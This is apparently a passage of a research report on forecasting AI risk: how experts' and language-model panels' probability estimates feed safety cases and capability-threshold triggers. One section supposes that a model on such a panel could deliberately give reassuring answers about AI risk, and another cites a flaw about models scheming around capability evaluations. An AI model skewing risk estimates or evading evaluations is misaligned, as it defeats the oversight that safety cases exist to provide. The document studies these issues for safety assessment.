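Barrett and colleagues used two rules from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. The *product rule* multiplies the probabilities of all the parts. The *sum-of-doubts rule* adds up the chances that each part is false and subtracts the total from 1:

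product: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

sum of doubts: P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The product rule is correct only if the parts are independent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the second rule holds without it, because the chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

For illustration, they assigned the three response claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% and allowed some doubt about the side-claims. The product rule gave 20% confidence in the seven-day response. The sum of doubts gave a negative confidence, which they rounded up to zero.

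To reach 95% confidence with seven equally reliable parts, each part needs a probability of about 99.3% under either rule. At 98% each, the product would be only 87%. Few experts can reliably distinguish 98% from 99.3%, so it may help to ask for the chance of failure instead, because 1 in 50 and about 1 in 140 look less alike.

The rules also penalise thoroughness, because any extra claim with less than 100% probability lowers the total, even if the developer added it to make a hidden assumption explicit. The developer can raise the total by supporting the same claim with two separate arguments. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is only 1%.

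Many safety engineers distrust such totals. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view. The developers of Assurance 2.0 advise using the totals to compare versions of an argument rather than treating them as reliable probabilities. Barrett and colleagues agree, though they found that producing the estimates can improve a safety case by showing which doubts matter most.

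Part of the difficulty is that the question can mix two probabilities. An expert who says she is "95% sure the risk is acceptable" may be thinking of the chance of an attack or of the chance that the argument contains a mistake. One solution is to write the first probability into the claim, such as "The chance of cyber damage above $1 billion in the first year is at most 1%." The experts then state how confident they are that this limit is right. Because the claim states an upper bound, a best guess alone can't support it.

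### SaferAI's pilot

Before its larger ransomware study, SaferAI tested whether experts could turn a benchmark result into a probability of this kind. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large American company. SaferAI asked the experts about one step, creating the malware, assuming that the group had already tricked its way into the company's systems and had full access to a language model.

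The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity puzzles. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest the model could solve. The researchers told them the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

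The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

The researchers had divided the experts into two groups, and much of the width of the second range comes from a disagreement between those groups. One group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real malware, which involves many connected problems. On the second task, the groups' final answers averaged about 42% and 28%. A trial that measured how much a model helps people with the real work might settle this disagreement, but asking for more estimates wouldn't.

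The pilot was also very small. Nine experts attended a two-hour workshop, with 15 minutes for each task, and two left halfway through. The researchers dropped the answers of two others after confirming in conversation that they had misread the question, which left five people for the harder tasks. In a large online survey with no follow-up, such answers would probably have stayed in the results.

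The wording left other gaps. Experts asked how well defended the company was and how long the criminals had. It was unclear whether the model could solve the task every time or only once in several attempts. The question also covered only "creating" malware, but the step in the risk model included deploying it, which is harder because the malware has to avoid detection.

The raw answers suggest another misunderstanding, as one expert seems to have judged each task on its own. This expert's final answers were 45% for the second task and 40% for the third, with the explanation that the earlier model might be more useful to the criminals. But if the third task is the hardest the model can solve, the model should be able to solve the second as well, so the probability shouldn't fall.

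A clearer question might be: "Imagine 100 criminal groups that have each entered a large company's network. Each can use a model that solves this task, and every easier one, at least nine times out of ten. How many groups would get malware running undetected within 30 days? Without AI, the figure is 25." Before inviting the panel, an organiser could test this wording by asking two or three people to explain it back.

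The order of the tasks may also have affected the estimates. Some participants said they felt drawn to raise their answer each time because the tasks got harder. Giving experts the tasks in different random orders would show how large this effect is. Murray and colleagues also asked only for best guesses, so the published range reflects disagreement between experts but not each expert's own uncertainty.

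### Errors across several steps

Suppose an attack has three steps, and an expert's best guess is that attackers have a 30% chance of completing each one. Multiplying gives 0.3³ = 2.7%. But suppose she is unsure how capable the model is. If it is weak, the chance is 10% at every step, and if it is strong, the chance is 50% at every step. She considers the two cases equally likely, so her average for each step is still 30%. The average chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

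(0.1³ + 0.5³) ÷ 2 = 6.3%

This is more than twice the first answer. The answers differ because one unknown, the model's ability, affects all three steps. If she were unsure about each step for unrelated reasons, 2.7% would be correct. The gap grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten steps, the correct average is about 83 times the product of her best guesses.

She can reach the right answer by assuming, at each step, that the attackers have completed the earlier ones. Success at the first step is evidence that the model is strong, which raises her probability for the second step to 43%. After two successes, her probability for the third is 48%. Multiplying 30%, 43% and 48% gives about 6.3%. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues asked experts to condition each step on the previous one. Specifying *all* the earlier steps is safer, because an expert who considers only the second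 when judging the third will say 43% again, which lowers the result to 5.6%.

Averaging across a panel can introduce the same error. If one expert says 10% for each of three steps and another says 50%, averaging their answers gives 30% per step and 2.7% overall. Murray and colleagues avoided this in their simulation by drawing all the values from one expert at a time, which keeps the low answers together and the high answers together. But this method does not account for a single expert being too optimistic about every step.

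*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, states that most current risk models assume independence, but this is rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Asking about every pair of estimates isn't practical, since ten estimates make 45 pairs. It is easier to name one or two shared causes, such as the model's ability and the quality of the company's defences, and ask for each probability under weak and strong versions of those causes.

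Assuming independence can make a safety case look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose a case needs seven claims to be true and each has a 90% chance. The chance that all seven are true is 48% if they are independent, but 90% if they are always true or false together. With safeguards, assuming independence can understate the risk. If three safeguards each fail in 10% of attempts, all three fail together in one attempt in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but in one in ten if the same trick defeats all three.

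For each step, an organiser therefore needs a best guess, bounds, and an explicit assumption about the earlier steps. She also needs the expert's view of what could make several estimates wrong in the same direction. If an expert writes "I may be underestimating the model throughout", the analyst has a reason not to treat that expert's errors as independent.

### Language models as panel members

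A full safety case can require hundreds of estimates, and a different panel might give different ones. Barrett and colleagues worry that outsiders can't trust probabilities they can't reproduce. They tried replacing the human panel with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies received a summary of one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds.

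This panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters on 100 of the forecasting site's questions that resolved after the model's training data ended. But its probabilities were less extreme, and so less informative. The researchers then asked it about eight possible flaws in the cyber safety case. When they repeated the whole procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but a model with a fixed bias would also give similar answers every time. Seven of the eight flaws received probabilities between 62% and 73%, so the estimates give a developer little help in deciding which to fix first.

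In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a more demanding test with newer models. They hid an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a panel of five simulated experts the other agents' results, and asked for the missing number. Across three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

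The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Filling in a missing score from similar ones is also easier than estimating how often criminals will succeed. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and a safety case for a new model often involves similar extrapolation.

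Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of the more worried human group by five points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. Opus 4.1 gave higher probabilities than either human group. Nobody knows which group was right, so GPT-5.1's agreement with one of them doesn't show that its answers were right.

Giving the simulated experts different roles added little variety. On the ransomware questions, estimates from the same model in different roles began 2.4 points apart and ended 0.5 points apart after discussion. Different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points. A panel of 50 copies of one model is therefore closer to one expert than to 50. An organiser who wants independent opinions should use several models and keep their first-round answers.

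SaferAI's ransomware study compared human experts with a simulated panel that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

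The simulated panel's ranges were also narrower, particularly for the most capable AI. Narrow ranges can change the best estimate of harm as well as the uncertainty around it. Suppose the number of attackers without AI follows the lopsided curve from the earlier example, which runs from 10 to 130 with 20 most likely and a mean of about 37. If a simulated expert puts the most likely number with AI at 22 but gives a range of only 10 to 40, the mean falls to 23, so AI seems to reduce the threat. In two of the study's nine scenarios, the model's answers similarly implied that the best AI of the time would lower the expected damage, partly because the ranges were too narrow and too symmetrical. Only one of the nine scenarios had a human panel for comparison.

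The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) applies the idea to whole catastrophes instead of steps in an argument. Every week, leading AI models search the web and forecast a range of disasters, and the institute publishes the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, from September 10, for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The table compares them with the median answers that human experts gave to a similar question a few months earlier:

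| Deadline | Four AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the benchmark uses questions with known answers, and among people, accuracy on such questions had almost no relation to beliefs about catastrophe. The institute describes automated forecasts as a supplement to human ones.

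The simulated ransomware panel estimated less harm than people did, while these four models estimated more. An analyst therefore can't correct for the difference by always adjusting a language model's estimates in the same direction.

### Models judging their own kind

A language model on such a panel estimates how dangerous language models are. It may share the blind spots of the system under review, especially if the same company trained both. A model with aims of its own could also deliberately give reassuring answers, which would defeat the purpose of the safety case.

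There is little evidence so far on whether models' estimates are biased in favour of AI models, and it is mixed. Barrett and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about eight possible flaws, and the only one it considered unlikely, at 19%, was that models might scheme to get around the training that evaluators use to reveal their abilities. This could reflect such a bias, but many people would also have rated scheming as less likely than the other flaws. In the institute's forecasts, GPT-6 Astra gave the highest 2050 risk of the four models, although a self-serving model would have had reason to give a low one, since it was the most powerful model OpenAI had assessed for cyberattacks. But a forecast on a public dashboard is weak evidence of the estimate a model would give when its own release is at stake.

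Hiding the name of the system under review might prevent favouritism, but it could also make the estimates worse. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the agents' names, the estimates lost most of their correlation with the true success rates. A detailed set of test results might make up for the missing name. It would be simpler to collect estimates from several companies' models, exclude those from the developer's own models, and check whether the excluded estimates of risk are systematically lower than the rest.

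Language models are already useful for finding badly worded questions. In the ransomware study, one item listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment when one is made, but four of the five simulated experts in each of Lorenz and Fritz's panels started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers. The researchers found this in the written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again, after which GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. An organiser could do this before the human panel meets, when fixing a mistake takes a few minutes and doesn't mean losing two experts' answers.

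### The format for a sub-claim

Most sub-claims in a safety case need an estimated probability of failure and an upper bound on that probability. A date is less useful because the safety case covers a fixed period of use. Verbal estimates such as "unlikely" are also less useful because an analyst can't multiply them to combine sub-claims. For a repeatable event, the organiser can ask: "Out of 1,000 attempts, how many would get past this safeguard? Give your best estimate, and a number that you are 95% sure the true figure does not exceed."

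The bounds can support a cautious conclusion without assuming independence. Suppose a case depends on three claims, and an expert gives upper bounds of 2%, 5% and 10% for their failure rates, each with a 5% chance of being too low. There is at least an 85% chance that all three bounds are right, in which case the safety case fails at most 17% of the time. If the developer needs 95% confidence in the total, each bound can have only about a 1.7% chance of being too low. Experts find such extreme quantiles hard to judge, which is another reason to keep the number of claims small.

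Some sub-claims need a different format. For the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, the expert needs to give at least a low, a middle and a high quantile, because the mean depends heavily on the upper end. For a one-off event, such as a particular company's executives switching off a particular system, the expert can give a single probability, and the analyst can test how much the conclusion changes if that probability is lower.

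Upper bounds on the listed steps don't give an upper bound on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model covers only some of the ways harm could happen, so the result may be closer to a minimum than to the maximum that safety assurance needs. The organiser should therefore also ask the experts how likely serious harm is by a route the safety case doesn't mention.

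## Forecasts as triggers for safeguards and policy

A safety case is about a model that a developer already has. Developers can also use forecasts to decide what to do before a model exists, such as when to start building safeguards. An organiser who wants a forecast for this purpose should identify the decision first and then write the question to fit it, because different decisions depend on different points of an expert's curve.

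### Working back from a lead time

Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build safeguards and accepts a 10% chance that a model will cross the capability threshold before they are ready. The developer has to start work 12 months before the date by which the forecast probability of crossing the threshold reaches 10%.

Expert A, from the pair with rival theories, gives the end of 2027 as her 10% date, and her median is the end of 2029. On her forecast, the developer must start work by the end of 2026. If it planned around her median and started at the end of 2028, it would have a 50% chance of being late. Starting at the end of 2027 would give it a 30% chance of being late. The organiser should therefore ask for the 10% date directly.

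The build time is usually uncertain too. Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to take six months or 18, and A's probability rises steadily within each year, from zero at the start of 2027. If work starts at the end of 2026, the chance that the safeguards are late is 5% for the six-month build and 20% for the 18-month build, or 12.5% on average. The developer would have to start two months earlier to bring the average back to 10%. An organiser should therefore ask both the engineers and the forecasters for a range.

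### Comparing a probability with a cost

Other decisions are about whether to act now. If acting costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p, acting is worthwhile on average when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose stronger safeguards would cost $30 million to run until the end of 2028, and a crossing without them would cause $200 million of harm on average. The safeguards are worth paying for if the probability of a crossing by then is above 30/200 = 15%. Expert A puts it at 30%, so the expected loss without safeguards is $60 million and the developer should pay for them. The developer should ask the panel a fixed-value question for this decision, "How likely is a crossing by the end of 2028?" If all the answers are well above 15%, the panel doesn't need to agree on an exact figure.

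The cut-off depends on how much of the harm the safeguards would prevent and on whose losses count. If the safeguards would prevent only 40% of the harm, the cut-off rises to 30/(0.4 × 200) = 37.5%, and A's forecast no longer justifies the cost. A developer that considers only its own legal liability, say $50 million, would set the cut-off at 60%, which is a reason for governments not to leave the choice to developers.

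For a catastrophe, the cut-off probability for acting can be very low. Spending $30 million to prevent a loss of $1 trillion is worthwhile at any probability above 0.003%, and few people can say reliably whether a risk is above or below that. When forecasts fall close to the cut-off, the organiser should ask for both a date and a probability. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, answers in the two formats differed by 20 percentage points at the 20-year mark, enough to reverse a decision.

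### What the EU Code requires

The European Union has written forecasts of this kind into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code or in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

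The part on dangerous capabilities, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities. For each risk with such tiers, they must estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Signatories must justify the estimates and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

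A regulator who receives only the range "end of 2027 to end of 2034", without knowing whether it is a 50% or an 80% interval, can't tell whether a developer with a 12-month lead time is already late.

Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but these estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code gives "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as one example of an acceptable answer. A developer can therefore comply using words that different readers interpret very differently.

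Two other provisions give forecasts more weight. Signatories must add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things, when setting it. A developer that has seen capabilities arrive earlier than it forecast should presumably allow for that error, but it can do so only if its forecasts were precise enough to check. Signatories must also take measures if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will "soon" stop being acceptable. A forecast alone can therefore oblige a developer to strengthen safeguards or restrict a release, though the Code doesn't define "soon" or specify how probable that change must be.

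A common format would remove much of this vagueness without any change to the law. According to the European Commission, a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the EU's AI Office, is meant to help them apply the Code coherently. The taskforce could agree that every signatory will report 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each tier, plus the probability of never reaching it. These dates would fit in the section on timelines to higher tiers in METR's (2025) sample framework for developers. The AI Office also needs people who can judge the forecasts. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and they called for a technical foresight unit.

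### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's declaration of November 10, 2026 shows how a forecast can meet a threshold. Under the company's policy, the pace of AI progress has doubled when one year brings progress that would have taken two years at the baseline rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes the baseline to be the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research.

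Anthropic's public position changed quickly across three versions of its securities filing, which Zinner compares. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, states that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

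The wording of an earlier estimate had already caused a dispute. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up progress, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

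To make its own estimate, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staffing, reading staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

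A probability would have been clearer than any of these phrases. If METR's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred midway between 1.3 and 3 (at 1.97), the chance that the true factor is at least two is about 48%. "Not yet two", "roughly two" and "plausibly more than two" all fairly describe that belief. The 48% is only illustrative, since METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses a different baseline period from Anthropic's policy. The policy doesn't specify how probable a doubling has to be before the company "expects" it. If the probability has to be above 50%, 48% isn't enough, but if 10% is enough, the company would have met the threshold well before its estimate got near two.

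Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published evidence. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's performance, but METR could not share them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders also won't be able to score the forecasts later unless Anthropic releases them.

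The episode also supports keeping "observe" in the policy alongside "expect". Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A trigger based only on those forecasts would not have gone off.

The consequences of meeting the threshold are not yet clear. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record all critical AI development activity and to use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. But the company wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. An early warning is of little use to a developer that then needs months to decide how to respond.

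### Asking staff how much AI helps

Anthropic has partly relied on its own employees' estimates to judge how far AI has automated research. In one system card, it reported that heavy users of its model estimated their own speed-up, with a median of two times and a mean of more than three. A few very high answers can raise the mean above the median in this way.

Neither figure answers the question in the policy, where Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress, which also depends on computing power and on how quickly ideas run out. "Productivity" is also ambiguous. If an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and AI doubles her coding speed, her week's work takes 60% + 20% = 80% of the time it used to, so she is 1.25 times as fast overall. If asked how much AI speeds her up, she could reasonably answer either 2 or 1.25.

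METR (2026) criticised another of the company's surveys in its review of the February risk report. It concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the framing, and the lack of detail in the questions. Another reason was METR's earlier research, which showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. People in that research tended to overestimate how much AI sped up their own work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey among the non-public evidence the risk report relied on, so most readers can't check the questions.

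A better survey would ask about specific tasks. The organiser could pick three tasks at random from those each employee finished last week, and ask how long each took and how long it would have taken without AI, with 10% and 90% quantiles for the second answer. For a few tasks, the company could randomly assign people to work with or without AI to see how far off employees' estimates were. The results would still measure the speed of tasks, not of AI progress, but the analyst could use them as an input when estimating the speed of AI progress.

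### One threshold for several developers

If each developer words its own threshold, forecasts about different companies are not comparable. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. For automated AI research, they began with the wording that three developers were using:

| Developer | Pace of AI progress that meets the threshold |
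|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline rate |
| OpenAI | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

The first two both amount to 12 months more progress than the trend would produce in the same time. A year at double speed produces two years of progress, and three months at five times the usual speed produce 15 months. Anterola and colleagues propose the second as the common minimum because it requires more advanced AI and so should be acceptable to every company.

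They tested it on Claude Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in the 134 days since Claude Opus 4.5, or about 44 points a year, compared with 16 a year in the baseline period. The ratio of 2.7 was well short of five but above the factor of two in Anthropic's own threshold, so whether progress was fast enough to count depended on which definition one used. Both definitions imply 12 months of progress beyond the trend, and the models gained about seven over those 134 days.

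The test is objective, but it gives a late signal because, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help with it. A company could also delay a release to keep the measured pace down. The baseline here is the slope between only two models, so a different pair could change the ratio considerably.

For cyberattacks, they propose a limit on expected harm, which is the number of attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, AI raises the chance of success from 4% to 6%, and each success costs $2 million. The additional harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $2 million = $40 million a year. If offering the model only to vetted customers cuts the exposure to a quarter, the additional harm falls to $10 million. The same model can be acceptable under one form of release and not under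 another. A regulator using this limit needs experts to estimate quantities and probabilities, not dates. The values in the paper are the researchers' own illustrations, which they would like to replace with estimates from panels using the IDEA protocol.

Triggers for biological weapons are harder to set because there are almost no past attacks to learn from. Anterola and colleagues specify one, but nobody can use it yet. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and an analyst would combine their answers in a simulation. The trigger would go off if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated scenarios, AI raised the chance of success by more than a preset limit, such as doubling it. The increase would also have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back, such as obtaining materials and delivering the weapon, because models already do well on the written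 planning questions.

The percentile matters as much as the limit. As written, the rule requires only a 10% chance that AI more than doubles the attackers' prospects. Readers might mistake this for a requirement that 90% of the simulations show a doubling, which would be a far weaker safeguard. The rule as written is suitably cautious, but overconfident experts can keep it from being triggered. Suppose a well-calibrated panel's median is a factor of 1.4 and its 90th percentile is 2.2, which triggers the safeguard. If the panel's range were only 40% as wide on a logarithmic scale, as some people's intervals are, the 90th percentile would be 1.7 and the safeguard would not be triggered. Such a rule therefore needs seed questions or some other check on the width of the experts' intervals.

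Sharp limits also work poorly with noisy measurements. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models helped people write protocols for biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's preset limit of two. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals. The difference between 1.97 and two is almost certainly smaller than the measurement error, so the company should have asked how likely it was that the true factor exceeded two.

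### The case for tripwires

Some researchers would prefer not to rely on forecasts at all. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue that governments too often try to predict the most likely disaster and prepare for that one. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. The UK's security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years, so a forecast that a risk is unlikely or distant can remove it from planning altogether.

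Developers' thresholds partly avoid this problem when they work as tripwires. The developer takes a specified step if a test shows that a model has a certain ability, so nobody has to predict the date. Mengesha and colleagues similarly recommend that governments prepare by building capacities that would help in many crises, such as the legal power to shut down a model running on rented computers.

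A tripwire works only if the response can be in place before the danger arrives. A developer can delay a release quickly enough, but safeguards that take 12 months to build would come too late. In most of the cases that Mengesha and colleagues rated in their pilot, a government could not have the necessary ability ready in time without preparing beforehand. Their ratings were few and preliminary, but the difficulty is general.

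A forecast can trigger preparation, such as hiring staff and building monitoring tools, because a false alarm wastes a limited amount of money. The restrictions themselves can wait for a test result, since they cost more and people are more likely to resist them if they are based only on a prediction. If a model might cross a threshold inside the company before anyone tests for it, as with automated research, the forecast may have to trigger some restrictions as well.

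### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

Everything so far assumes that forecasters report what they believe. An employee whose forecast could delay a product has a reason to misreport, and a scoring rule is unlikely to stop her. Suppose she believes there is a 30% chance of a crossing, and the company will delay the release if her answer is 15% or more. Reporting 14% worsens her expected Brier score by only (0.30 − 0.14)² = 0.026. If the release affects her bonus or the value of her shares, that penalty is trivial by comparison. Someone who wants stronger safeguards can exaggerate the risk for an equally small penalty.

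The direction of the bias isn't always obvious. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR carried out its assessment while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A claim that AI is speeding up the company's research might attract investors, but it might also attract regulators. Outside reviewers have interests too. METR accepts no payment for its work, but its research depends on AI companies giving it access to their models and free use of them. It has still criticised Anthropic in public.

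It is better to ask employees and outsiders separately and publish the difference than to replace employees with outsiders. Replacing them would remove one bias but lose information, because employees know about models that the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz reports that including recent internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. If employees consistently give lower risk estimates than outsiders who have seen the same evidence, a regulator should ask why.

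Most developers lack the internal checks that might catch a forecast skewed in the company's favor. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against practices from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

A subtler problem arises when someone chooses the format after seeing the answers, because that choice can change the result without changing any forecast. For example, Experts A and B's combined chance of a crossing by the end of 2031 is 34% with a linear pool but just under 10% with quantile averaging. If a developer's threshold for acting is 15%, the choice of rule determines whether it acts, and an analyst could defend either rule in good faith.

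Companies can also change their thresholds. In April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that many models already met its threshold for novel biological weapons if the wording was read literally. It thought that reading was a poor guide to the real risk and expected to revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated research. The revisions may well be improvements, since a threshold that every model has crossed can't serve as a warning. But when a company rewords a threshold after its models appear to meet it, readers can't easily tell whether the company is correcting the threshold or making an excuse.

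### Registering the question beforehand

Medical researchers deal with a similar temptation by registering their main outcome before a trial begins. A developer could do the same for a forecast that will decide something important, and lodge these details with a regulator or auditor before anyone answers:

- the exact question, including the event, the deadline and who will judge whether it has happened
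- the elicitation format, and what to do with answers such as "never" or 0%
- who is on the panel, and which members have a financial interest in the result
- the rule for weighting and combining the answers
- the cut-off, and the action that follows if the forecast reaches it

For the lead-time example, the entry might read: "Each quarter, ten experts, at least seven from outside the company, will give their 10%, 50% and 90% dates. We will combine them with an equally weighted linear pool. If the pooled 10% date is less than 15 months away, we will start building the safeguards within 30 days." The cut-off is 15 months rather than 12 because the surveys are three months apart. With a 12-month cut-off, a developer could learn in March that it should have started in January.

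Registration shouldn't prevent improvements to the questions. If an organiser finds that experts have misread a question, she should correct it but ask both the old and new versions for one round, so that readers can see how much of any change in the forecasts comes from the wording. The EU Code already requires signatories to explain each update to their safety framework in a changelog, and the same log could cover changes to the questions.

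Secrecy is a harder obstacle, since a forecast of an unreleased model's abilities may help competitors. The developer could give the full forecast to a regulator immediately and publish it a year later, when it will be much less useful to competitors. Under the Code, the AI Office already receives an unredacted copy of each signatory's framework, including the timelines. Publication would let outsiders score the forecast, which gives an employee who expects it some reason to be honest even when nobody can check her answer at the time.
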